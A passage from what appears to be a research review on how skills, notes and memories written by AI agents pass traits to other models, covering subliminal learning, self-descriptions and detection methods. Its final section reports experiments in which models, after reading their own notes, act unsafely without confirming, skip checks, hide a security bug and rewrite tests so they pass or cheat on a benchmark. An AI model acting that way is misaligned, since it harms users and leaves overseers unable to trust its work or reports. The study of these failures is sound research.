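On the unpractised tasks, GPT-5.4's library gave both of the other models better results than the libraries they had written for themselves. For gpt-oss-120b the improvement was 21.5 points, although it lost 12.8 on the practised tasks. In the other direction, GPT-5.4 did worse with either borrowed library than with its own. (The Gemini library's results on unpractised tasks varied by more than 30 points between runs when other models used it, so those figures deserve little weight.)

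Skills written by a weaker model can still help a stronger one. With the library from gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72.4 per cent of the practised tasks, 13 points below its result with its own library (a negative author effect) and 27 points above its result with none (a large, positive store effect). A company that moves to a stronger model may therefore gain a lot by keeping its old skills, and even more by having the new model write new ones.

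Moll and colleagues suggest that a strong writer can explain how an environment works, and that a weaker model can follow the explanation even if it could never have produced it. When a strong model uses a weak writer's library, it lacks explanations that it would have worked out for itself.

They don't credit the writer's strength alone, however. Their method changes the library only after a trial on up to 36 earlier tasks, in which the change must fix more failures than it causes and break no more of the previously successful tasks than the existing library does. They also gave the same two weaker models skills and notes that GPT-5.4 had produced under five other methods, without this check, and success on unpractised tasks stayed near or below 35 per cent. A strong writer wasn't enough without the check, but the check was the same for every row of the table and the rows still differ, which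 suggests that the writer matters once the skills have passed a test.

The model that does best at the task is also not always the best writer. Without a library, Gemini scored highest of the three models on the practised tasks, but its library was the worst for every reader on those tasks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, MiniMax solved 93 per cent of the full set of 126 tasks without skills and Claude solved 94 per cent, but MiniMax wrote much less useful skills than Claude did.

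*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating this ability. A reader first worked through practice tasks. Five writers then each distilled the records of that work into a skill, and the reader tried new tasks with each skill. Because the records and the reader stay fixed, differences between the skills' effects come from the writers. GPT-5.4's spreadsheet score rose by 4.3 points with a skill it wrote from its own records, and by 14.7 points with one that the much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from the same records. Averaged over all six readers, Flash-Lite was the best writer of spreadsheet skills and GPT-5.4 the worst, although GPT-5.4 was the best at the spreadsheet tasks themselves.

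The model that did the original work also affects the resulting skill. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, revised skills for office and programming tasks using records from different models. Skills based on a single model's records led to test accuracies between 36.0 and 59.4 per cent across models, while skills based on several models' records reached 73.1 per cent. A plausible reason is that what works for several models is less likely to be a quirk of one.

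More surprisingly, records from weaker models produced more transferable skills than records from stronger ones. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in a smaller test of two spreadsheet skills written by GPT-5.4-mini. The skill based on GPT-5.4's records helped all six models that used it, while the one based on a small Qwen model's records harmed some of them. The two findings may be compatible. Failures can show the model writing a skill what to warn against, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments, records that contained only failures always produced the worst skills. The best mixture of successes and failures varied by domain.

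### When a good skill does harm

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the reader did worse with the skill than without one in 25 per cent of writer-reader pairings across all five domains. The share was 13 per cent for spreadsheets and software engineering, but 47 per cent for ALFWorld's household chores. On those chores, GPT-5.4 gained from every writer's skill, while both Qwen models and Flash-Lite did worse on average.

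A skill can make a model perform worse even if none of its advice is bad. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote one set of skills for household chores at three levels of detail, kept the underlying principles the same, and tested the versions on four sizes of the Qwen3 model. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with the middle version, and the 14- and 32-billion models did best with the longest. The 8-billion model did best with no skill, succeeding in 32.1 per cent of cases, compared with 25.0 per cent with the middle version.

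The records of its attempts suggest why. Without the skills, the 8-billion-parameter model often went straight to the goal in a few actions, but with them in its context, it explored and deliberated more than the chores required. This change in habit made it worse at the job, though a human reviewer would probably have approved the skills.

Yu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the skills repeatedly for each reader and kept the versions that worked best. Their system, MASA, brought the 8-billion model to 57.9 per cent. The poor fit therefore came from the pairing of skills and model, and could be fixed. This kind of tuning makes skills less portable, because the search selects whatever suits one reader. Likewise, we can't assume SkillOpt's gain in mathematics extends beyond Qwen3.5-4B until somebody tries the skill on another model.

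Skills can also fail when the tools or the work change. Moll and colleagues moved skill libraries to a second hospital benchmark with a different way of calling tools. The model's success rate fell from 51.5 per cent without skills to 47.2 and 45.7 per cent with the two transferred hospital libraries, because the old instructions led it to issue malformed calls. Belikova and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved skills between professions. A PDF skill developed on project managers' tasks helped with more of those tasks, but using it for data scientists' work, or using the data scientists' skill for project managers' work, lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers wanted summaries from their PDFs, while data scientists wanted data. Neither failure involved a change of model, so if the tools or the work change during a model upgrade, a drop in performance is weak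 evidence against the model that wrote the skills.

### What the writer keeps and what it leaves out

Huang and colleagues first tested whether layout explains the differences between writers. They rewrote the same skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, and found that the format had no significant effect on any of the six readers. Changing the writer had a clear effect on five of them. This fits the failure of restyled notes in Goyal and Ray's test, and it suggests that writers differ mostly in what content they select.

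One pair of spreadsheet skills shows that specific details matter. The better skill pointed out that some programs don't calculate formulas that an agent enters as text, and told the reader to enter the finished values. The worse one offered platitudes such as "resolve the contract before coding". Both probably came from records of real work, but only the better skill's writer kept the specific problem.

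Skills that offer only platitudes can still read well. When GPT-5.4 judged pairs of skills by their text alone, it picked the more useful one 46.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Where the two differed by at least five points in actual benefit, it was right in only 15.8 per cent of cases. Asking it to look for specific failures, concrete actions and warnings about risky steps raised its overall accuracy to 73.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues derived those criteria from pairs in the same experiment, so the figure is probably too high. But giving the criteria to the skill writers as guidance also improved new skills in all nine combinations tested.

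Code can also contain unnoticed omissions. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a program to fetch profiles of dog breeds, and the program passed on empty fields for rare breeds without a warning. The missing check did no harm until later programs needed those fields and crashed.

What a model chooses to record is the first trace of its disposition in these files, because those choices recur from one history to the next and measurably affect another model. In Goyal and Ray's preliminary check, Llama's notes were longer than Qwen's (about 159 kibibytes against 143) but preserved less of the required evidence, so a shortage of space can't explain the difference. The instructions also affected how much was preserved. An earlier set-up preserved only 46 per cent of the evidence, and coverage improved after Goyal and Ray changed how they allocated the space and asked more firmly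 for completeness.

Llama tends to leave things out of its notes, so a model that reads them knows less, but it doesn't become more inclined to leave things out itself. Skills can also change how the reader works. On the spreadsheet tasks, they led GPT-5.4 to check its results more, and they led the small Qwen3.5-9B to attempt elaborate procedures inside the workbook that it often couldn't carry out reliably. Huang and colleagues did not compare these new habits with those of the models that wrote the skills, so the habits may have come from those models or from the records they were summarising.

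## Whether a model's preferences pass through the text it writes

A skill that recommends checking results can make the model that reads it check more, whichever model wrote the skill. It is less obvious whether a model's preferences also get into text that contains no rule about them. A model might put them there on purpose by describing its own character as well as it can, or they might leave faint statistical traces in text about something else, even a list of numbers. Researchers have tested both, and the results depend heavily on whether the next model only reads the text or also trains on it.

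### Ten models describe themselves

The self-descriptions in the Quine Test, which moved most readers away from the model that wrote them, came from ten models built by nine labs. Babu and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can write a text that makes another model choose as it does. (A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code.)

They started with 200 questions, each a choice between two short options, and kept the 110 on which at least five of six models did not change their choice when the order of the options was reversed. One is a choice between a memorable rounded figure and the exact decimal figure for a headline. Others concern foreign aid, AI governance and the model itself.

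Each model first answered the questions several times under a generic instruction, and these answers were used to estimate the probability of each choice. In a separate conversation, it described its values, preferences and way of deciding in about 100, 500 or 2,000 words. A second model then received the description as its system prompt and answered the same questions. The 500-word descriptions were tested with 20 pairings of writer and reader.

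To score a pairing, Babu and colleagues compared the two models' choice probabilities question by question, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Imagine that somebody sees one answer and has to guess which of the two models gave it. The divergence measures how much the answer helps, in bits. It is 0 if both models choose with the same probabilities, and 1 if they always choose opposite options. The fidelity score is one minus the average over all $n$ questions:

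$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{JSD}(p_i, q_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' choice probabilities on question $i$. If the writer always picks the first option and the reader picks it half the time, the divergence is about 0.31, so that question contributes 0.69. A fidelity of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean two models agree on 89 per cent of the questions.

A model tested twice scored 0.979 against itself on average, because its answers vary a little from run to run. Two different models, with no description in either prompt, scored about 0.89. This is the baseline $B$. The transfer gain is the reader's fidelity to the writer when it has the description, minus the baseline:

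$$T = F_{\text{cross}} - B$$

The average gain was −0.014 with the 100-word descriptions, −0.018 with the 500-word ones and −0.013 with the 2,000-word ones. At 500 words, the gain was clearly negative in ten of the 20 pairings and clearly positive in only one. For these models and questions, the data rule out an average gain of 0.01 or more from any kind of self-description in the system prompt.

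Babu and colleagues tried to improve the descriptions by telling the writers that the text would run another system, and by telling readers to answer exactly as the described entity would. Neither instruction helped. They also had another model rewrite the descriptions over five rounds, using the questions the reader had got wrong. In five of six pairings, no rewrite beat the original on the practice questions. In the sixth, a rewrite scored 0.006 better on the practice questions but changed a gain of 0.065 on the real questions into a loss of 0.104.

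Readers could act on a prompt. When given a list of the writer's answers, readers in all three groups of models copied them with a fidelity of 0.955 to 0.960.

### One pair in detail

The models DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5-Air are a typical pair for which the description backfired. The table shows GLM-4.5-Air's fidelity to DeepSeek-V3 with different texts in its prompt.

| Text in GLM-4.5-Air's prompt | Fidelity to DeepSeek-V3 |
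|---|---|
| Generic instruction only | 0.886 |
| DeepSeek-V3's 500-word description of itself | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek-V3's choices on the half of the questions not being tested | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-V3's answers to all 110 test questions | 0.960 |

The description lowered the score by 0.055, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.015 to 0.099. In the opposite direction, GLM-4.5-Air's description brought DeepSeek-V3 0.018 closer, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

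On average, models that read a description of their own character made choices slightly less like their earlier ones. Across the ten models, average fidelity to the earlier choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918 after they read their own descriptions, and to 0.954 after they read an essay on ocean currents. A fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3 that read its own description scored 0.929.

Readers seem to respond to this kind of text in their own way, whichever model it describes. Each reader was in a group with two other models, and Babu and colleagues checked which of the two it had moved further towards. It was the model that had written the description in 46 of 96 cases, and chance would give 48. A more sensitive comparison did find a small effect of the writer. Readers were 0.006 closer to a model when they had its description than when they had a third model's, a difference at the limit of what the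 experiment could detect.

One pair, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.3, shared a base model, the pretrained network that companies develop further into different assistants. The two agreed at 0.915 before reading anything, above the average for unrelated pairs, and reading each other's descriptions lowered that agreement by 0.031 and 0.042. A successor built on the same base as its predecessor may likewise resemble it from the start, and an auditor could mistake that resemblance for the influence of files the predecessor wrote.

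### Why an assigned character transfers

Models can adopt a character from prose if somebody has spelled that character out. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words each, one favouring caution and human oversight, one favouring exploration and autonomy, and one weighing everybody's welfare impartially. Three models answered the questions and wrote descriptions of themselves under each policy. Other models then read either the policy or the description. Reading the policy raised their fidelity to the writer's choices under that policy by 0.198, and reading the description raised it by 0.185. On the same questions, descriptions of the models' native preferences, meaning those they show under a generic instruction, changed fidelity by −0.010.

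The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the difference. A model under a policy has the rules in its context and can restate them, whereas a model describing its native preferences has to work out what they are. Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions based on the writer's recorded choices did no better, and neither did a plain list of its choices on half of the questions.

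A more plausible explanation is that a policy is a short rule that determines the answers to many questions, while native preferences are a looser collection of leanings from training, so knowing some of them would be little help in predicting the rest. This is still a conjecture. Babu and colleagues note that a list of 110 answers is a short message, so a text could in principle carry a native profile.

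The policies also left more room for improvement. Readers' fidelity started at about 0.68 with the policy profiles and 0.86 with the native profiles of the same three models. That helps explain the size of the gain, but not why the native descriptions produced no gain, since the list of answers raised fidelity from the same starting point.

The test covers only single choices between short options, not style, reasoning or work with tools, so it can't show whether a habit such as deleting files without asking would transfer. It also favours models with stable preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the entry test because it changed its choice too often when the order of the options changed.

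Agents also rarely store descriptions of themselves. Their notes are mostly about users and tasks, and an explicit goal in such a note is more like the policies than the self-descriptions. On this evidence, anyone auditing old files should worry more about a single plainly stated preference than about the general personality of the model that wrote them.

### Traits hidden in unrelated output

All of this concerns models that read a text. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that training on a model's output can pass on a trait that the output never mentions. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

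1. A model, the teacher, gets a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, usually about 10,000 of them. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
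5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different phrasings.

The student often names cats far more than before. The trait can also change slightly during transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tracked 30 traits in each of several categories and found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3 per cent of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. They found the same clustering of related traits when students trained on mathematics solutions or Python code, which resemble an agent's skills and memories much more closely than random numbers do.

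Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it: if teacher and student share their starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. For a simple squared-error loss, the reasoning takes a few lines. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. On a given input, their outputs differ by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap of that step with the teacher's own change is

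$$\delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about. A student with other starting weights has a different $J$, and the guarantee disappears.

The theorem covers a single small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't directly apply to the experiment with cats, where the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. According to the paper, the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output teaches the student to produce a similar shift without the prompt.

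### Between different models

The same work found that traits did not pass between two unrelated 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3. After Qwen students were trained on numbers from OLMo teachers, the share of answers in which they named cats fell from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, dogs from 10.1 to 5.2 per cent, and tigers from 8.4 to 2.6 per cent. When OLMo students were trained on numbers from Qwen teachers, the rates for cats and dogs rose by 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, and the rate for tigers fell.

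Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which aspects of being "the same model" matter for passing on a preference. They used Pythia, a family of very small open models with versions that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's preferred animal, and the median gain in those runs.

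| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without one. Occasional runs were exceptions, including one in which a student with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points. The runs covered a wide range of training settings, so they are better evidence that large gains are possible than of how likely they are.

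Part of the signal is in how often the biased teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies. The random sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, and 5 to 36 per cent in four somewhat larger OLMo models.

Larger models show the same dependence on the base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy, then had it answer ordinary instructions. Students built on the same base model and trained on these answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and by 32.5 in another, where they reached 59.8 per cent. A student from the unrelated Nemotron family reached 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. The effect also extended beyond favourite animals to a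 skill the teacher learned through training.

Preferences can pass between model families through ordinary language. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that this happened with everyday answers even after filters had removed every detectable reference to the subject. Follow-up work discussed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, and human readers could often identify these traces. The transfer may therefore depend on meaning that the filters missed and that any model can pick up.

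### Is the effect an artifact of one training method?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. The rank $r$ limits the number of directions in which training can change the original matrix.

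Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for a preference for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. If so, it would pose little risk to a company that trains all of a model's weights.

Feng and colleagues traced the weak results at low ranks to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one rate throughout, but low ranks need a larger one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3 per cent of the time. LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary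 for it, since full training also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 sequences, and Tang and colleagues obtained the effect with full training in Pythia.

For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. Their findings about the amount and variety of training data are more relevant to agents' records. Training high-rank students on 10,000 sequences 40 times had less effect than training them on 25,800 different sequences twice. An agent in daily use produces a large and varied set of records, which favours transfer.

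Nief and colleagues also found that an inherited preference can depend on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student to prefer wolves under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent under the prompt that calls it Qwen, which is below the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues' results don't bear on this finding, because they trained and tested their students under the same prompt. A company that tests a new model under a different system prompt from the one in its training data could miss an inherited trait.

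### Does reading alone pass on a hidden trait?

A model that loads an old note doesn't train on it, so subliminal learning in the strict sense can't occur. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of a similar effect through reading. Six agents, all running the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, formed a chain in which each wrote to the next. The researchers told the first agent to love a certain three-digit number and to spread that love. They chose the number because this model is more likely to pick a particular animal as its favourite when told to love that number.

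After each of 20 conversations, the researchers asked every agent its favourite animal 200 times, with its messages in context. They excluded the conversations whose messages mentioned the animal, which were under 1 per cent of the total. All six agents still named it more often than the model did before any conversation, and the increase shrank with each step along the chain. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also raised the rate, so the hidden effect is only the difference between the rates for the two kinds of number.

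The result shows that reading messages can change a model's preferences in a direction that none of the messages mentions. But the agents expressed their enthusiasm for the number openly, and the link between the number and the animal was in each reader's weights. Weckbecker and colleagues point out that such links are specific to a model. An agent running a different model could learn to like the number without changing its opinion of animals. A legacy artifact could therefore have this effect on an updated version of the same model if the link survives the update, but probably not on an unrelated model.

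The researchers also searched all 1,000 possible numbers for the strongest ones and deliberately set the first agent to spread them. An ordinary memory file doesn't go through such a search, so accidental transfer by this route is less likely, though nobody has measured it.

Other work on groups of agents concerns influence that anyone can see in the messages. Both good and bad dispositions can evidently spread this way. *Alignment Propagation* (Zheng, Hsing and colleagues) reports that cooperative behaviour trained into one agent spread to untrained agents through discussion and negotiation. *Mind Viruses* (2026) covers goals that agents spread by persuasion and save in files.

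### Training the next model on old records

The distinction between reading and training no longer holds if a company trains models on its agents' stored records. It has good reason to do so, because the records show how real tasks went. But deleting the files would not remove a trait that had entered the weights this way. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model whose successors could inherit its bias from training data it wrote, even if the data contained only code or mathematical reasoning and nothing political.

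How much a successor inherits should depend mainly on its base model. If it starts from the same base weights as the agent that wrote the records, training on the records could pass on traits that no line in them expresses. If the company has trained a new base, most such traits should be lost, judging by the Nemotron student and the exchanges between Qwen and OLMo. Changing suppliers is therefore a partial safeguard, unless some of the records came from an older model on the new supplier's base.

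Visible habits pass on whether or not the two models share a base. For example, a model can learn to delete files without asking from a transcript in which an agent does so. Companies should therefore remove bad examples first, but this won't be enough when the models share a base, because in the experiments traits passed through data even after researchers had filtered out every mention of them. Testing the successor only for its predecessor's known faults may not be enough either, since Zhao and Zhong's student models often moved further towards a related trait.

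The size of the risk in practice is hard to judge. Researchers deliberately gave most of the teachers a single strong preference, while an ordinary agent has many weaker ones. Real records also contain user messages and tool output, which dilute the agent's own text. None of these experiments trained a successor on an agent's notes and task records, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which more complex behaviours can transfer.

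Two new methods could help to screen records before or during training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that a prompted teacher's output fits the teacher's own prompt better than any other. If the teacher had prompt $s^{*}$, the expected error in predicting its output with another prompt $s$ is

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^{*})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

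The second term measures how far the model's answers to a request $x$ under $s$ differ from those under $s^{*}$. It is zero when the two prompts are the same and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. A search for the prompt that best predicts the data should therefore recover the original prompt. The SALVE program first finds a string of numbers that works as a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. It named the teacher's favourite animal from number sequences alone in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best earlier method.

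SALVE suits traits that come from a prompt, such as an operator's slanted instruction to an agent. It was less reliable when researchers produced the trait by altering the teacher's internal activity. Dispositions from training might be harder still for SALVE, because there may be no short text that reproduces them, as the failure of native self-descriptions in the Quine Test suggests.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. They train copies of one base model separately on several sets of data from the same teacher, such as different kinds of task, and compare the resulting changes. What the model learns about each task differs from set to set, while a trait of the teacher should appear in all of them in much the same way. With $\bar{\Delta}$ as the average change in the weights and $S$ as a matrix that records how the changes vary between sets, they estimate the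 direction of the trait as

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks whatever varies a lot, leaving mostly what is constant. An investigator can then amplify the change in this direction to see what the model starts to talk about, or remove it. The method found animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, and removing them hardly affected performance on the tasks.

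The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no worrying trait. In an agent's records, the most consistent feature might be a harmless house style or an instruction that every user gave. The method also assumes that the trait plays no part in the tasks. That is true of a love of cats but may not be true of a habit of skipping confirmations, which helps an agent finish its work.

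## How notes turn single requests into standing rules

A model can start skipping confirmations because one user got tired of its questions, even without any training. The notes quoted earlier, in which Claude recorded that a user values speed or doesn't want to confirm actions, come from experiments by Liang and colleagues on how such notes affect a model's behavior after the original task ends. Nobody attacks the agent in these experiments. The user makes a reasonable request, the model saves it, and the same model later acts on it where it no longer fits. Liang and colleagues call this the memory trap.

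### Where the limits get lost

A preference has a scope, the situations in which it is meant to apply, and the model can exceed it when writing the note or when acting on it. To keep the two apart, Liang and colleagues write $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which a history $H$ justifies a preference or procedure, $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ for the situations that the memory $m$ covers as worded, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ for those in which the agent $\pi$ actually acts on it. A note is too broad if it covers any situation that the history doesn't justify:

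$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\varnothing.$$

Suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation $x$ outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the memory was too broad and the agent followed it as written. If $x$ is also outside $\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent applied the memory to a case its wording didn't cover.

In their minimal example, acting at once is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful in all others. A note consists of an action and the context it applies to. The complete note is $m_{\text{full}}=(\text{act},\,c_0)$. The shortened note, $m_{\text{gist}}=(\text{act},\,\cdot\,)$, omits the context, so it applies to every situation.

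An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm with $m_{\text{full}}$. With $m_{\text{gist}}$, it also acts immediately on every task outside the original context $c_0$, so the share of its actions that do harm is $P(x\neq c_0)$, the probability that a task falls outside that context. If one later task in ten resembles the original chore, that share is 90 per cent. Checking the note for false statements would not reveal the problem, because the action in the note is still correct for the original chore. An agent that acts outside $c_0$ even with $m_{\text{full}}$ has instead misread the note.

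A raw transcript is the history itself, so it can't overstate what happened. Any harm it causes must come from how the model reads it, which is why the experiments compare notes with transcripts.

### Permission to skip a check

The notes came from 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old TODO file or revoking an unused development token. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six dismissive phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note, and the software loaded that note at the start of a new session with a different task.

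In 200 of the new tasks, investigating revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In another 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have exposed the problem. A judge model gave the chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the new tasks a median of 9.

Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1 per cent of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 per cent, depending on the group of tasks, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent. All the notes came from coding tasks, but they led to unsafe actions about as often in everyday tasks. In one of these, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to cancel a Wednesday care visit because family would be there anyway. The record showed that the carer gave eye drops on that visit and that the son had no training. In ten runs without memory, the model always raised this before cancelling or did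 not cancel. With a note from a task about deleting benchmark results, it cancelled in all ten runs without raising it.

The notes also led both models to skip optional checks, which is harder to excuse because a user who doesn't want to answer questions has given no opinion about checks that the agent can run alone. Notes from users who had only asked for speed, without mentioning confirmation, also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to 51–72 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 13–28 per cent for Opus 4.7.

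Much of this seems to happen because the notes are poorly written. Across five Claude models, 69 to 94 per cent of the permission notes stated a standing rule that would apply in all future sessions. Liang and colleagues had a judge rate 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion up to permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The judge rated 93 per cent of the notes broader than what the user had said, by about two levels on average.

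But the narrower notes were only slightly safer. Those at the middle of the scale or below led to unsafe actions in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15 per cent of its permission notes, yet its notes still made it act unsafely more often in all four groups of tasks. So the models overreached when reading notes as well as when writing them, and anyone who audits old notes by their wording alone will approve many that cause harm.

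### Kindness and rigour

Another experiment concerned feedback. In some sessions, a user described a painful event, such as a failed exam, and asked for kindness. In others, a user was angry that earlier reviewers had let errors through and wanted strict criticism. Each model saved notes from ten messages of each kind and later judged work that the user presented as their own.

The notes about kindness made the models more lenient. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29 per cent of the errors in mathematical solutions, up from 22 per cent without memory. When asked to choose the better of two poems, it picked the user's weaker poem in 55 per cent of cases, up from 21. One solution contained the false equation 66/1326 = 12/221. Without memory, Opus 4.7 missed this error in two of ten runs. When given notes from users who wanted kindness, it missed the error with nine of the ten notes. Those notes could fairly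 be read as a request for a gentler tone, but not as a request to approve wrong answers.

The notes about rigour had a larger and more consistent effect. Without memory, the models reported flaws in at most 4 per cent of 40 sound arguments. With the notes, the share rose to 65 per cent for Sonnet 5, 61 for Opus 4.7, 54 for Fable 5 and 46 for Opus 4.8. All five Claude models also gave lower grades to fully correct olympiad proofs. The notes about rigour may have had more effect partly because about 92 per cent of them contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48 per cent of those about kindness.

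### Tests that protect a bug

In the third experiment, the memory held a procedure rather than a preference. Programmers write tests that compare a program's output with the expected output. During ten practice sessions, the program was correct and locked against changes, but its test was out of date. Updating the test was the right fix, and the models recommended it in their notes for next time.

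Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 cases, so that the locked program contained a broken safeguard and the failing test was right. The proper response was to leave the test alone and report the problem. In 77 to 82 per cent of runs with their notes, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3 to 12 per cent of runs without memory.

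One of the broken programs gave administrator rights to anyone with an unknown role. The five models hid this defect in 33 of 60 runs with notes and in none of the 15 runs without them. In 30 of the 33, the new test required that an unknown role could delete things, so the test would fail if a programmer later fixed the bug. In one run, Opus 4.7 rewrote the test and mentioned only in its closing report that the bug looked like a real security problem. It explained that it had followed its usual pattern.

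The procedure also spread to ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. The instructions forbid changing the tests, so a model can pass only by cheating.

| Model | Cheating without memory | Cheating with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 | 28 to 30% | 4, 16 and 19 points higher |
| Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

In one run, Opus 4.8 first noted that the task concerned Django, a web framework, and "not the small repo pattern in my memory notes". After a failed submission, it decided that the task matched the pattern exactly and edited the test. It read the notes too broadly, even though it had already recognized their limit.

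The newer Sonnet and the newer Opus were each more affected than their predecessors, but Fable 5, the strongest of the five, hardly changed. This is partly because Liang and colleagues counted runs that hit a limit of 300 messages as honest. If we look only at finished runs, Fable 5's cheating rises from 22 to 34 per cent. Notes can change which runs finish, so neither figure is fully reliable. Fable 5 was nearly unaffected by notes about confirmation, but it rejected more than half of the sound arguments after notes about rigour.

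### Notes compared with transcripts

The table shows how often each model acted unsafely without asking in everyday tasks, and how often it weakened the test in broken-safeguard cases. Each cell gives the percentages with no memory, with a transcript and with notes.

| Model | Unsafe actions | Weakened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | <1 / 34 / 79 | 11 / 45 / 78 |
| Opus 4.7 | <1 / 23 / 58 | 12 / 9 / 77 |
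| Sonnet 5 | 11 / 14 / 39 | 3 / 1 / 82 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 / 17 / 16 | 5 / 1 / 41 |
| Fable 5 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 |

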